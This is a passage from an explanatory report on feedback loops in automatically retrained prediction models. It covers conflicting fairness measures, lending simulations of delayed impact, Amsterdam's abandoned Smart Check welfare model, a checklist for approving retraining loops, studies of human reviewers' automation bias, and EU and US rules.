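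- **Decision thresholds.** The model stays the same, but the bank uses a different cut-off for each group. This takes effect at once, without retraining.

Reweighting helps if the recorded difference between groups comes from past decisions, such as charging one group higher interest rates. If the difference would exist without those decisions, the new model will underestimate that group's risk.

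Each kind of correction can target any of several measures of fairness, and these can give conflicting results for the same model. The table shows four of them for the first version of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
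|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

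The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but against Dutch nationals by the false discovery rate.

Two other measures matter for lending. Equal opportunity requires a bank to approve the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay. Outcome parity compares how the groups fare afterwards, for example in wealth.

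Better engineering can't remove the conflict if the groups differ in how often applications need investigating. The Amsterdam figures imply that about 47% of applications from Dutch applicants and 60% of those from others needed it. Suppose a new model flagged 60% of the applications that needed investigating and 30% of those that didn't, in both groups. Out of 100 Dutch applicants, it would flag 28 rightly and 16 wrongly. Out of 100 others, it would flag 36 rightly and 12 wrongly. The false positive rates are equal, but the false discovery rates are 36% for Dutch applicants and 25% for the others. Somebody therefore has to decide which gap matters most before software can reduce it.

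### When equal approval rates hurt borrowers

Most of these measures describe decisions at one moment. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how decisions affect people afterwards. In their credit simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. Lending to someone with an 80% chance of repaying therefore raises that person's expected score by 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points. Lending at a 60% chance lowers the expected score by 15 points, and the break-even chance is two-thirds.

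Banks are usually more cautious than that, because a default can cost them the whole loan while a repayment earns only interest. Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank is more cautious than its borrowers need to be and simply maximises profit, its lending never lowers a group's average score. The bank may still refuse many people who would have gained from a loan.

A fairness rule can add those beneficial loans or go too far and add harmful ones. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from a small group and 900 from a large one. In the small group, 20% of applicants have an 80% chance of repaying. In the large group, 70% of applicants do. Everyone else has a 60% chance. A default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, so it profits only from applicants whose chance is above 75%. Under demographic parity, it has to approve the same share of both groups. Approving 50 more people in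 the small group, each with a 60% chance of repaying, costs it less than refusing 450 good customers in the large one.

| Rule | Approved in the small group | Average score change, small group | Average score change, large group | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | +6 | +21 | 15 points |
| Demographic parity | 70% | −1.5 | +21 | 22.5 points |
| Demographic parity, if the extra borrowers have a 70% chance of repaying | 70% | +9.75 | +21 | 11.25 points |

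In the second row, the rule leaves the small group worse off and further behind. The study covers a single round of lending, but a model retrained on the new scores would start from the wider gap. In the third row, the rule works as intended, because the extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise refuse but who gain from a loan on average.

The bank would also make fewer harmful loans if the smaller group were instead the larger one, because it would then comply mostly by refusing people in the other group.

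Liu and colleagues applied their model to American credit scores from 2003 for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule did harm, because the bank was so cautious that even the additional loans were fairly safe. The repayment rates come from real data, but the model assumes that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A smaller drop after default would make harm less likely.

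Fairness rules also work better when the bank underestimates a group's chance of repaying. If applicants it rates at 60% really have an 80% chance, the extra loans made under these rules raise their scores. This matters in a loop with selective labels, where the bank may never have tested its low estimate.

Liu and colleagues found conditions in which equal opportunity harms a disadvantaged group while demographic parity helps it. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would with no fairness rule. This can happen when the group is so unequal internally that the bank already approves a larger share of its creditworthy members than of the other group's.

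Their alternative is to choose loans directly for their effect on the disadvantaged group's scores, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related training method, in which a model counts as fair only if its measured delayed impact stays within set limits. Engineers can combine those limits with ordinary fairness measures. Both approaches need a good estimate of how a loan affects a borrower, which many banks don't have.

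### When too little fairness is costly

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used a similar lending model to study the opposite mistake, correcting too little. They gave fairness a weight between 0, where only the bank's profit counts, and 1, where only fairness counts. Fairness meant a low rejection rate for whichever group the bank rejected more often. For each of 200 weights, they found the best cut-offs on existing data, applied them to 500,000 simulated applicants, updated the applicants' scores, and applied the same cut-offs again.

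For some weights, a higher weight would have left the bank or the worse-off group better off in the second round without leaving the other worse off. The table gives the results under three assumptions about how much a repaid loan helps the borrower. In all three, a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were too low for everyone | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest sensible weight |
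|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants hardly changed.

The reason is that lending to applicants just below the bank's break-even point costs it little, and they may become good customers. In these simulations, a default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned, so it broke even at an 83% chance of repayment. Suppose an applicant has an 82% chance and a repaid loan earns a profit of 1. The first loan loses the bank 0.08 on average. If the borrower repays and the higher score means an 88% chance next time, a second loan earns 0.28 on average. Because the borrower has an 82% chance of repaying the first loan, the prospect of a second is worth about 0.23, which more than covers the initial loss.

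These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. A cautious bank refuses some applicants who would benefit from loans. A modest correction extends lending to them, but a larger one also extends it to people it would hurt.

Two assumptions may make the case for correction look stronger than it is. The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out what the bank lost on the extra loans in the first. The simulations also deduct 50 points from anyone the bank refuses. With a gain of 75 points for repaying, a loan is then better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying, whereas Liu and colleagues put that threshold at 67%.

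The definition of fairness also made a large difference. When the aim was to equalise the two groups' rejection rates, the correction partly involved rejecting more white applicants, whose cut-off rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88% of the total, so the bank lost more on them than it gained on the other group, and it did best with no correction.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a bank's accuracy can improve while its lending harms borrowers. In an extreme version of the simulation, repaying never raised a score and defaulting always lowered it. As the fairness weight rose, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their prospects got worse. The bank's accuracy still improved, because more of these people were now clearly bad risks whom it could correctly refuse. Software that tracked only accuracy and approval rates would show improvement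 on both.

### Equal decisions or equal outcomes

One round can't show whether a correction holds up over time. For *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator that runs for thousands of rounds, with 12,000 men, who start out richer, and 12,000 women. Borrowers who repay get richer, and people apply more often if their group is wealthy or has recently had loans approved. The lender learns by trial and error and takes into account how applicants respond to its decisions.

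The lender's objective was profit minus a penalty for inequality. In one version, the penalty depended on the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women (the equal opportunity measure), and in another, on the gap in average wealth. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| What the lender aimed for | Final wealth gap | Total profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
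| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

Equalising approvals achieved almost nothing in the long run. The lender soon met the target, so the penalty disappeared and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Creditworthy men and women then had nearly equal chances of approval when they applied, but men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each 200-step period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%. A dashboard of approval rates would not have shown this, because it covers only people who apply.

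The penalty for unequal wealth continued to have an effect because men's head start kept reopening the wealth gap. The penalty cost the lender about a third of its profit. Nearly everyone received a loan at some point under the penalty, whereas 15% to 26% of each group never did under the equal opportunity versions.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equity requires a target based on outcomes, but their results support this only for the version that penalises the gap. When the lender instead tried to raise the figure for whichever group was worse off, the wealth gap ended at 208 with the approval target and 3,082 with the wealth target, under which women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's. This new disparity was larger than the one left by a lender that ignored fairness. The 208 isn't reliable, though, because the results varied enormously between runs.

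The lender also overcorrected when it ignored applicants' responses. With the same penalty for unequal wealth, women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's, and the final gap was 745.

This simulation favours generous lending because it leaves out the harm that Liu and colleagues describe, in which a default makes the borrower poorer. A lender that chose its target from these results alone might approve many people who would be better off without a loan.

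Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, propose another long-term target. They add up how much each person's qualifications improve over the whole series of decisions, and require the average gain to be the same for both groups. They argue that this need not conflict with fairness in each decision. They also cite work by Kun Jin and colleagues showing that the usual fairness penalties may fail when the model changes its own data.

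### Correcting a gap with old figures

Long-term outcomes may be the better target, but they take longer to measure. A bank can compare approval rates the same day, but it may need a year to learn who repaid and far longer to see an effect on wealth. Software that keeps adjusting in the meantime can make a disparity worse.

In this invented example, the gap between two groups is 10 percentage points. After every round, software adjusts the decision thresholds by a fixed multiple of the latest available measurement of the gap. Nothing else affects the gap.

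| Size of each correction | Figures it uses | Gap in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the gap | Current round | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.1 |
| 1.2 times the gap | Previous round | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 |
| 0.25 times the gap | Previous round | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 |
| 1.2 times the gap, but only after the last correction shows up in the figures | Previous round | 10, 10, −2, −2, 0.4, 0.4 |

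With current figures, the software overshoots slightly, then settles, and the gap is gone almost at once. With figures that are one round old, the same rule turns a gap of 10 into −2, then responds to the old 10 again and takes the gap to −14. The swings then grow by about 10% a round, and the group that the software disadvantages changes every few rounds.

Smaller corrections and longer waits between them both solve the problem. With no delay, this kind of adjuster settles if each correction is less than twice the gap. With a delay of one round, the limit is one times the gap. For a lender that adjusts monthly using figures that are a year old, the limit is about an eighth of the gap, and avoiding swings altogether requires corrections of no more than about 3% of the gap. Such a lender would do better to adjust its thresholds once, wait for the results and then decide whether to adjust again.

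Real gaps are also noisy, especially in small groups, and depend on much more than the threshold. The limits in this example are therefore best treated as upper bounds.

### How rarely anyone tests corrections in a loop

Recommendation systems retrain constantly, so they are a natural source of evidence on which corrections last. Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that tested a correction with model updates, either over several simulated rounds or on live users. They screened 347 papers and kept 24, of which 22 were about recommendation systems.

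Many of the 347 papers were on other subjects, so the search doesn't show that only 7% of corrections get a proper test. An earlier survey they cite, on recommenders' tendency to favour popular items, is a better guide. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies used only recorded data, which doesn't change in response to a correction, and never updated the model.

Only six of the 22 recommender studies reported both fairness and performance. Studies that relied on live users alone were the most one-sided, with six of the seven measuring only performance, such as how often people clicked. Industry researchers took part in 17 of the 24 studies, so companies clearly care about these corrections, but their published tests mostly show that a correction doesn't hurt the business.

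A correction that passes a test at the start can still fail later. Stoecker and colleagues cite a 2022 simulation of systems that suggest new social connections, in which corrections that worked at first failed over many rounds of retraining.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented failure of a bias correction in use comes from Amsterdam. Its welfare department began designing the Smart Check model in 2019, after Dutch authorities had spent years relying on crude or discriminatory fraud scores. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children, of childcare-benefit fraud, and it resigned over this in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to do better by consulting outside experts and testing for bias. The city later gave journalists several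 versions of the model.

When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally decided whether to pass the application to an investigator, who could demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first decision, reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that found a real problem. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

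The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone whose risk score exceeded 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age. A person made every final decision. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's list of algorithms, one employee checked each flag, another investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the benefit.

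The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it had labels only for people who had been investigated, a problem known as selective labels. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The label was also partly a matter of opinion, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices along with real warning signs.

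In March 2022 the city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, asked the city to stop the experiment, calling it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's comments, but it went ahead with the experiment.

For its main measure of fairness, the city chose the false positive share, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall equally on different groups. It first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The results were bad:

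- People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals.
- People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.
- Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

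The team then reweighted the training data. For cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that hadn't deserved it. On the same test applications, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

Other gaps grew. The false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants moved further apart, as expected when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the city's reweighting, which corrected only for nationality, increased the difference.

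In 2023, the city let the reweighted model screen all new applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. This time the flags had real consequences, and the biases had changed again. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than people of other nationalities. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. In late November, the city announced that it was abandoning the project.

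Lighthouse Reports explains part of this by the training data, in which most people deserved investigation. This made the model's threshold too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have fixed that by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the test period, or the reweighting may have fitted the test applications too closely. The pilot may also have been too short to measure each group's error rate precisely.

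The question was harder to settle because Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no group of applicants from the same months who had gone through the old process. If the city had assigned some applications to caseworkers at random, it could have compared the two processes.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. When they repeated parts of the original analysis, they couldn't reproduce it exactly, though the main findings were the same. The register still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

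Smart Check shows a bias correction failing in deployment. The city reweighted the model once and never trained another version on the pilot's results, so feedback from one model to the next can't have caused the reversed bias. An automated remediation loop might well have responded to the reversal by reweighting the data in the other direction and deploying the result, based on only a few months of applications.

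## Approving the loop before deployment and overseeing it afterwards

In Amsterdam, people saw from the pilot's results that the bias had reversed, and they ended the project. With an automated loop, nobody has that opportunity unless the designers build it in. A reviewer therefore has the most influence before launch, when refusing approval is easier and nobody yet depends on the system.

### Eight things to ask for

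The list below follows from the theory, simulations and cases in the earlier sections. No law or standard prescribes it, and its numerical limits are judgements. The order matters because a reviewer needs the earlier answers to assess the later ones.

1. A map of how decisions reach the data. For every outcome in the training set, the team should know which model version scored the case, what staff did about the score, and whether that could have changed the outcome. The map should also show which cases have no outcome because of a decision. Without it, a team may choose the wrong repair, such as reweighting approved loans when high interest rates caused the defaults. Other models belong on the map too, since a hospital's kidney model can alter the data for its mortality model. Block approval if the logs don't connect decisions to outcomes.
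2. An estimate of feedback strength, with its sign and a range. This guards against swings and runaways. Block approval if the range includes values at which the loop wouldn't settle, or if the team assumed zero without checking. Where decisions depend on a cut-off, the team should also count the cases close to it.
3. A simulation in which the population reacts. Replaying old records can't reveal model-caused drift. The simulated people should respond to each new model as strongly and as slowly as the team thinks real people would, and the team should report what happens to them as well as the error rate. Block approval if the loop does worse than leaving the current model alone, even when the simulation includes realistic outside drift.
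4. A source of data the model did not shape, such as random loan approvals, a holdout set or an independent survey. This guards against entrenchment, which the loop's own data can't reveal. Block approval if there is no such source, unless the map shows that decisions can't reach the data at all.
5. Limits on change per update. These contain the damage from a bad version. The most useful unit is the share of people whose decision would change. A second limit should cover the total change since a person last approved a version, because twelve monthly updates that each reverse 2% of decisions could together reverse nearly a quarter. Block approval if the limits apply only to the model's settings or its average error.
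6. Subgroup checks. Amsterdam's correction for nationality widened the gap for full-time parents, so the checks must include groups that nobody set out to help. They also need enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 50% and 60%, a team needs about 385 people in each group. Block approval if a gap exceeds a limit set in advance, or if the team would change many decisions in a group too small to check.
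7. Written stop conditions. Once a team has invested in a system, it will find reasons to explain away bad results. The team should specify when to freeze updates and, separately, when to take the model out of use. Block approval if every condition is a fall in accuracy, because accuracy can fall when a preventive model works and rise when a harmful one makes its own predictions come true.
8. A named person able to halt the loop. Otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else will act. Block approval if this person needs permission from a manager whose targets depend on the loop, or can't stop it in a drill.

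### The list applied to a hospital

In the hospital example, doctors treat everyone the model flags. Of every 1,000 patients, the model flags 100, and treatment lowers their risk of a complication from 50% to 20%. Suppose the team now wants software to retrain the model every quarter, on about 1,000 patients, and deploy each new version automatically. Doctors get an alert when the predicted risk exceeds 30%. The table shows the completed form for this example, with invented figures.

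| Item | What the team submitted | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Alerts lead to treatment, which prevents complications. The log contains alerts and outcomes but not treatments. | Blocks approval. Nobody can tell prevented complications from false alarms. |
| Feedback | Self-defeating. Treatment moves the recorded risk of all 100 flagged patients from 50% to 20%, so they cross the cut-off together. | Blocks approval. The loop won't settle. |
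| Simulation | With retraining, complications alternate between 65 and 95 per 1,000 patients. With the current model, they stay at 65. | Blocks approval, unless outside drift would do more harm than this. |
| Data the model did not shape | Records from before doctors could see the alerts, and a proposal to withhold 30 alerts at random. | Enough to check the model, if the ethics committee agrees. Not enough to retrain it every quarter. |
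| Limit on change | An update may add or remove at most 5 alerts per 1,000 patients. | Acceptable. The first retrained model would remove 100, so this limit would stop it. |
| Subgroups | Forty flagged patients a quarter are over 70. Their complication rate has a margin of about 12 points either way. | Too imprecise. Four quarters together would give about 6 points. |
| Stop conditions | Take the model out of use if precision falls below 40%. | Blocks approval. Precision fell to 20% because the alerts worked. |
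| Named person | The intensive-care consultant on duty can freeze updates, and did so within five minutes in a drill. | Acceptable. |

A better stop condition would count complications among all patients. The hospital could freeze updates whenever a quarter has 80 or more complications per 1,000 patients. When the expected number is 65, this rule has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, and it has about the same chance of missing a rise to 95. The count can also rise because patients are sicker, so people still have to find the cause.

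The reviewer should reject the automatic retraining loop and keep the old model running. That is the safe state for this hospital, because the model's alerts prevent 30 complications in every 1,000 patients. If the team starts recording treatments, it could later propose a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment, and have a person approve every update.

### How much to automate

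The same answers determine how much automation to allow. If a loop fits more than one row of this table, the lowest one applies.

| Degree of automation | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Decisions can't affect the data, outcomes arrive quickly for every case, and errors are cheap and reversible | Weather forecasting |
| Automatic within limits | The whole range for the feedback coefficient lies between −0.5 and 0.2, the team has a steady supply of data the model did not shape, and errors are reversible | Video recommendations, with some videos placed at random |
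| Human approval for each update | Errors do lasting harm, outcomes arrive late, or feedback is stronger than that, but the loop settles in simulation and the team has data the model did not shape | Lending, with some applicants approved at random |
| No retraining | The team has no data free of the model's influence, or retraining does worse in simulation than leaving the model alone | The hospital above |

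The limits on negative and positive feedback are unequal because the two kinds fail differently. With feedback of −0.5, each retraining halves the remaining error, although the predictions alternate above and below their final value as they settle. With feedback of 0.2, the watch-time loop settles 25% above the signal and passes every accuracy check, so nobody is likely to notice the inflation.

The retraining loop must also be unable to change its thresholds, because limits that software can rewrite don't effectively constrain it. A model that nobody retrains still needs a date by which people decide whether to keep it, since changes outside the loop will eventually make it wrong.

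### Do reviewers notice wrong outputs?

Human approval protects people only if the approvers notice faults. Experiments on people who check individual AI outputs are discouraging.

Two studies tested how people respond to biased AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models. Without AI, or with an unbiased model, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the model favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory model as one designed to be fair, so their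 oversight didn't prevent discrimination.

Clinicians do somewhat better, but not well. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on written cases. Unaided, they made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A normal model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model's lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, the loss was still 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

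Training people to use AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given AI advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no such errors.

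Approving a retrained model may be easier in one respect than reviewing single cases, because the approver sees totals, which can reveal a bias that no single case would. Amsterdam found its reversed bias by comparing error rates across groups. But if the totals come from the loop's own data, an approver could read them perfectly and still approve an entrenched error. Approvers should therefore see results from data the model did not shape, and ideally make a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation.

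An organisation can also test its approvers by adding deliberately faulty updates to the queue and counting how many they reject. If they catch 10 out of 10, the organisation can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 74% of similar faults. If they catch only six, requiring approval for each update is a much weaker safeguard than it appears. The approvers also need the power to refuse an update. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway.

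### Looking after a model in use

Hospitals have thought harder than most organisations about maintaining models after launch. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, describe four approaches that a maintenance programme should combine:

- Developers choose inputs and training methods that are less sensitive to change.
- Staff look out for planned changes, such as a new coding system, and adapt the models beforehand.
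- Software monitors performance and triggers updates.
- Doctors and nurses report predictions that look wrong or have stopped being useful.

An automated remediation loop mostly follows the third approach. It detects a new coding system only after the predictions have gone wrong, whereas someone who reads the hospital's upgrade schedule can prevent the fault. Users may also report errors before any alarm goes off, but Davis and colleagues want to rely on these reports only as a last resort, because patients may already be at risk and users who notice errors lose trust in the tool.

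A monitored metric can worsen because a model is being used on different people, even if the model itself works about as well as before. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a suicide-risk score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They measured how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. The typical monthly figure was 19 during the first year. It jumped in February 2021 because the hospital had started using the score on a much broader population, and was typically 136 from then on, so precision had fallen from about 5% to under 1%. Among the original kind of patient, the figure was still 22. A loop that retrained whenever precision fell would have replaced the model unnecessarily.

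In the last year of the study, actual readmissions may have been falling relative to the number predicted by the medical center's other model. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean better care or a less accurate model. They say more research is needed on how to update a model after its own success has changed the outcomes.

Some licences forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a commercial model, so a hospital that finds a fault may have to switch the model off or wait for the vendor to fix it. A reviewer should read the licence before approving a maintenance plan that depends on local updates.

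Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose a team with five roles: a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist, and a representative of patients or the community. The representative will achieve little without authority. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its experiment over the objections of its Participation Council.

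They also work through an example in which a sepsis model becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 or over. The software disables alerts for that group, and the team finds that a change in hospital routine has altered the timing of the inputs. Engineers recalibrate the model, check its fairness and run it for seven days without showing doctors its predictions. The model then goes back into use.

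Besides its safety benefit, the pause provides outcomes that the model did not shape, because the patients' doctors get no alerts. In a longer version of the example, the engineers retrain on those data. The drawback is that these patients go without alerts, as in a holdout set, though here the software selects them by age instead of at random. The silent test can show whether the predictions are sensible, but not how doctors will respond to them, and seven days is too short to measure 30-day mortality.

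For faults that may have harmed patients, Fosset and colleagues therefore recommend a trial. In one design, the hospital switches on the corrected model in one group of wards after another, in random order, so that the wards still waiting provide a comparison. This would also give a reviewer the data needed for item 4 on the list.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must design them to prevent biased outputs from distorting later inputs, or at least to reduce that risk "as far as possible". They must also have suitable measures to deal with any such loops. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions on welfare benefits and many medical devices.

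This duty covers the whole loop, but it has gaps. The article sets no test or threshold, so a developer must decide what "as far as possible" means. It covers systems that "continue to learn", which clearly describes an automated remediation loop but less clearly describes a model like Wisconsin's, which staff retrained once a year. The emphasis on biased outputs also fits the hospital's case poorly, since its original predictions were correct and caused trouble because doctors acted on them.

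Other articles cover planned changes, oversight and monitoring:

- **Planned changes.** A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a learning system don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The exemption covers changes in performance as well as in the system. A provider can hardly predict performance without estimating feedback, so the second and third items on the approval list would help here. But the article doesn't mention feedback, and for credit scoring the provider carries out the assessment itself.
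- **Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of their tendency to trust it too much. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a course on AI and still made more mistakes. Nothing in the article requires a person to approve each retrained version, or anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.
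- **Duties of the user.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, and to suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep its logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a loan that takes years to repay, or for Scotland's score, which predicts admissions over the next 12 months. Without the old logs, nobody can connect a decision to its outcome.
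- **Monitoring.** The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This could cover a kidney model that alters a mortality model's data. But the provider doesn't have to collect any data that the system did not shape. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which would be a good place to ask for such data.

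Most of this doesn't bind anyone yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on conformity assessment and monitoring are in other parts of the Act, but they have little effect until the high-risk classification applies. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit some duties for those products, including the one on feedback loops.

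The high-risk rules apply to systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore launch a loop in November 2027 and stay outside these rules for years. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change, and a lender has an interest in arguing that it doesn't.

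The July amendment also lets more organisations exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must show that other data wouldn't do, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but a correction can look successful at first and then reverse, as Amsterdam's did. A team that deletes the data after a successful first test can't use them to check the next version. It would do better to plan repeated checks from the start and settle the legal basis for each one.

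CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that third parties, as well as the original provider, can modify a system, which can also shift responsibility for it. A hospital that buys a model and adds its own retraining loop could take on the provider's duties if the change is substantial. The original provider would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

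### What American regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as medical devices. Under a predetermined change control plan, it authorises specified future changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. The FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose plan allows minor recalibration but no major change to its architecture.

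This is similar to the limits on change in the approval list, and it forces a manufacturer to think about updates before making the first one. But the plan is organised around changes to the device, while much of the risk in a loop comes from how doctors respond to it. A recalibration could stay within the plan, pass its tests on recent records and still train the model to score treated patients as if they had never been in danger. A hospital or manufacturer can prevent this by specifying in the plan where the training data comes from and requiring treatments to be recorded.

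Guidance for American banks is less binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Much of its advice would help a reviewer. It recommends validating a model before first use, comparing predictions with outcomes, and looking at risks that arise when several models depend on the same data. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. This describes a useful approver better than anything in the EU's article on oversight.

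But the guidance doesn't mention models that shape their own data. Its list of reasons why a model may stop performing as expected includes changes in clients and market conditions, but not the model's own decisions. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose the lender whose interest rates cause the defaults it predicts. The guidance also defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, so it hardly covers creditworthy people whom the bank wrongly refuses.

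The guidance covers conventional credit models but not generative or agentic AI, so it may apply to only part of an automated loop. If a bank uses a language model to diagnose faults and rewrite the credit model, as in the self-healing experiment with GPT-4, the guidance covers the credit model but not the software that repairs it. The bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

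A loop could meet all these American and European expectations on paper and still entrench an error. Legal compliance is therefore a poor substitute for the approval list, though the list would supply much of the evidence a regulator might want.

### Does strict approval delay needed repairs?

The best argument against these checks is that a faulty model does harm while people deliberate. Fosset and colleagues make this argument about clinical trials, which often take several years from design to publication. In 2016, new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A trial under way at the time could have ended up evaluating a model that should no longer have been in use.

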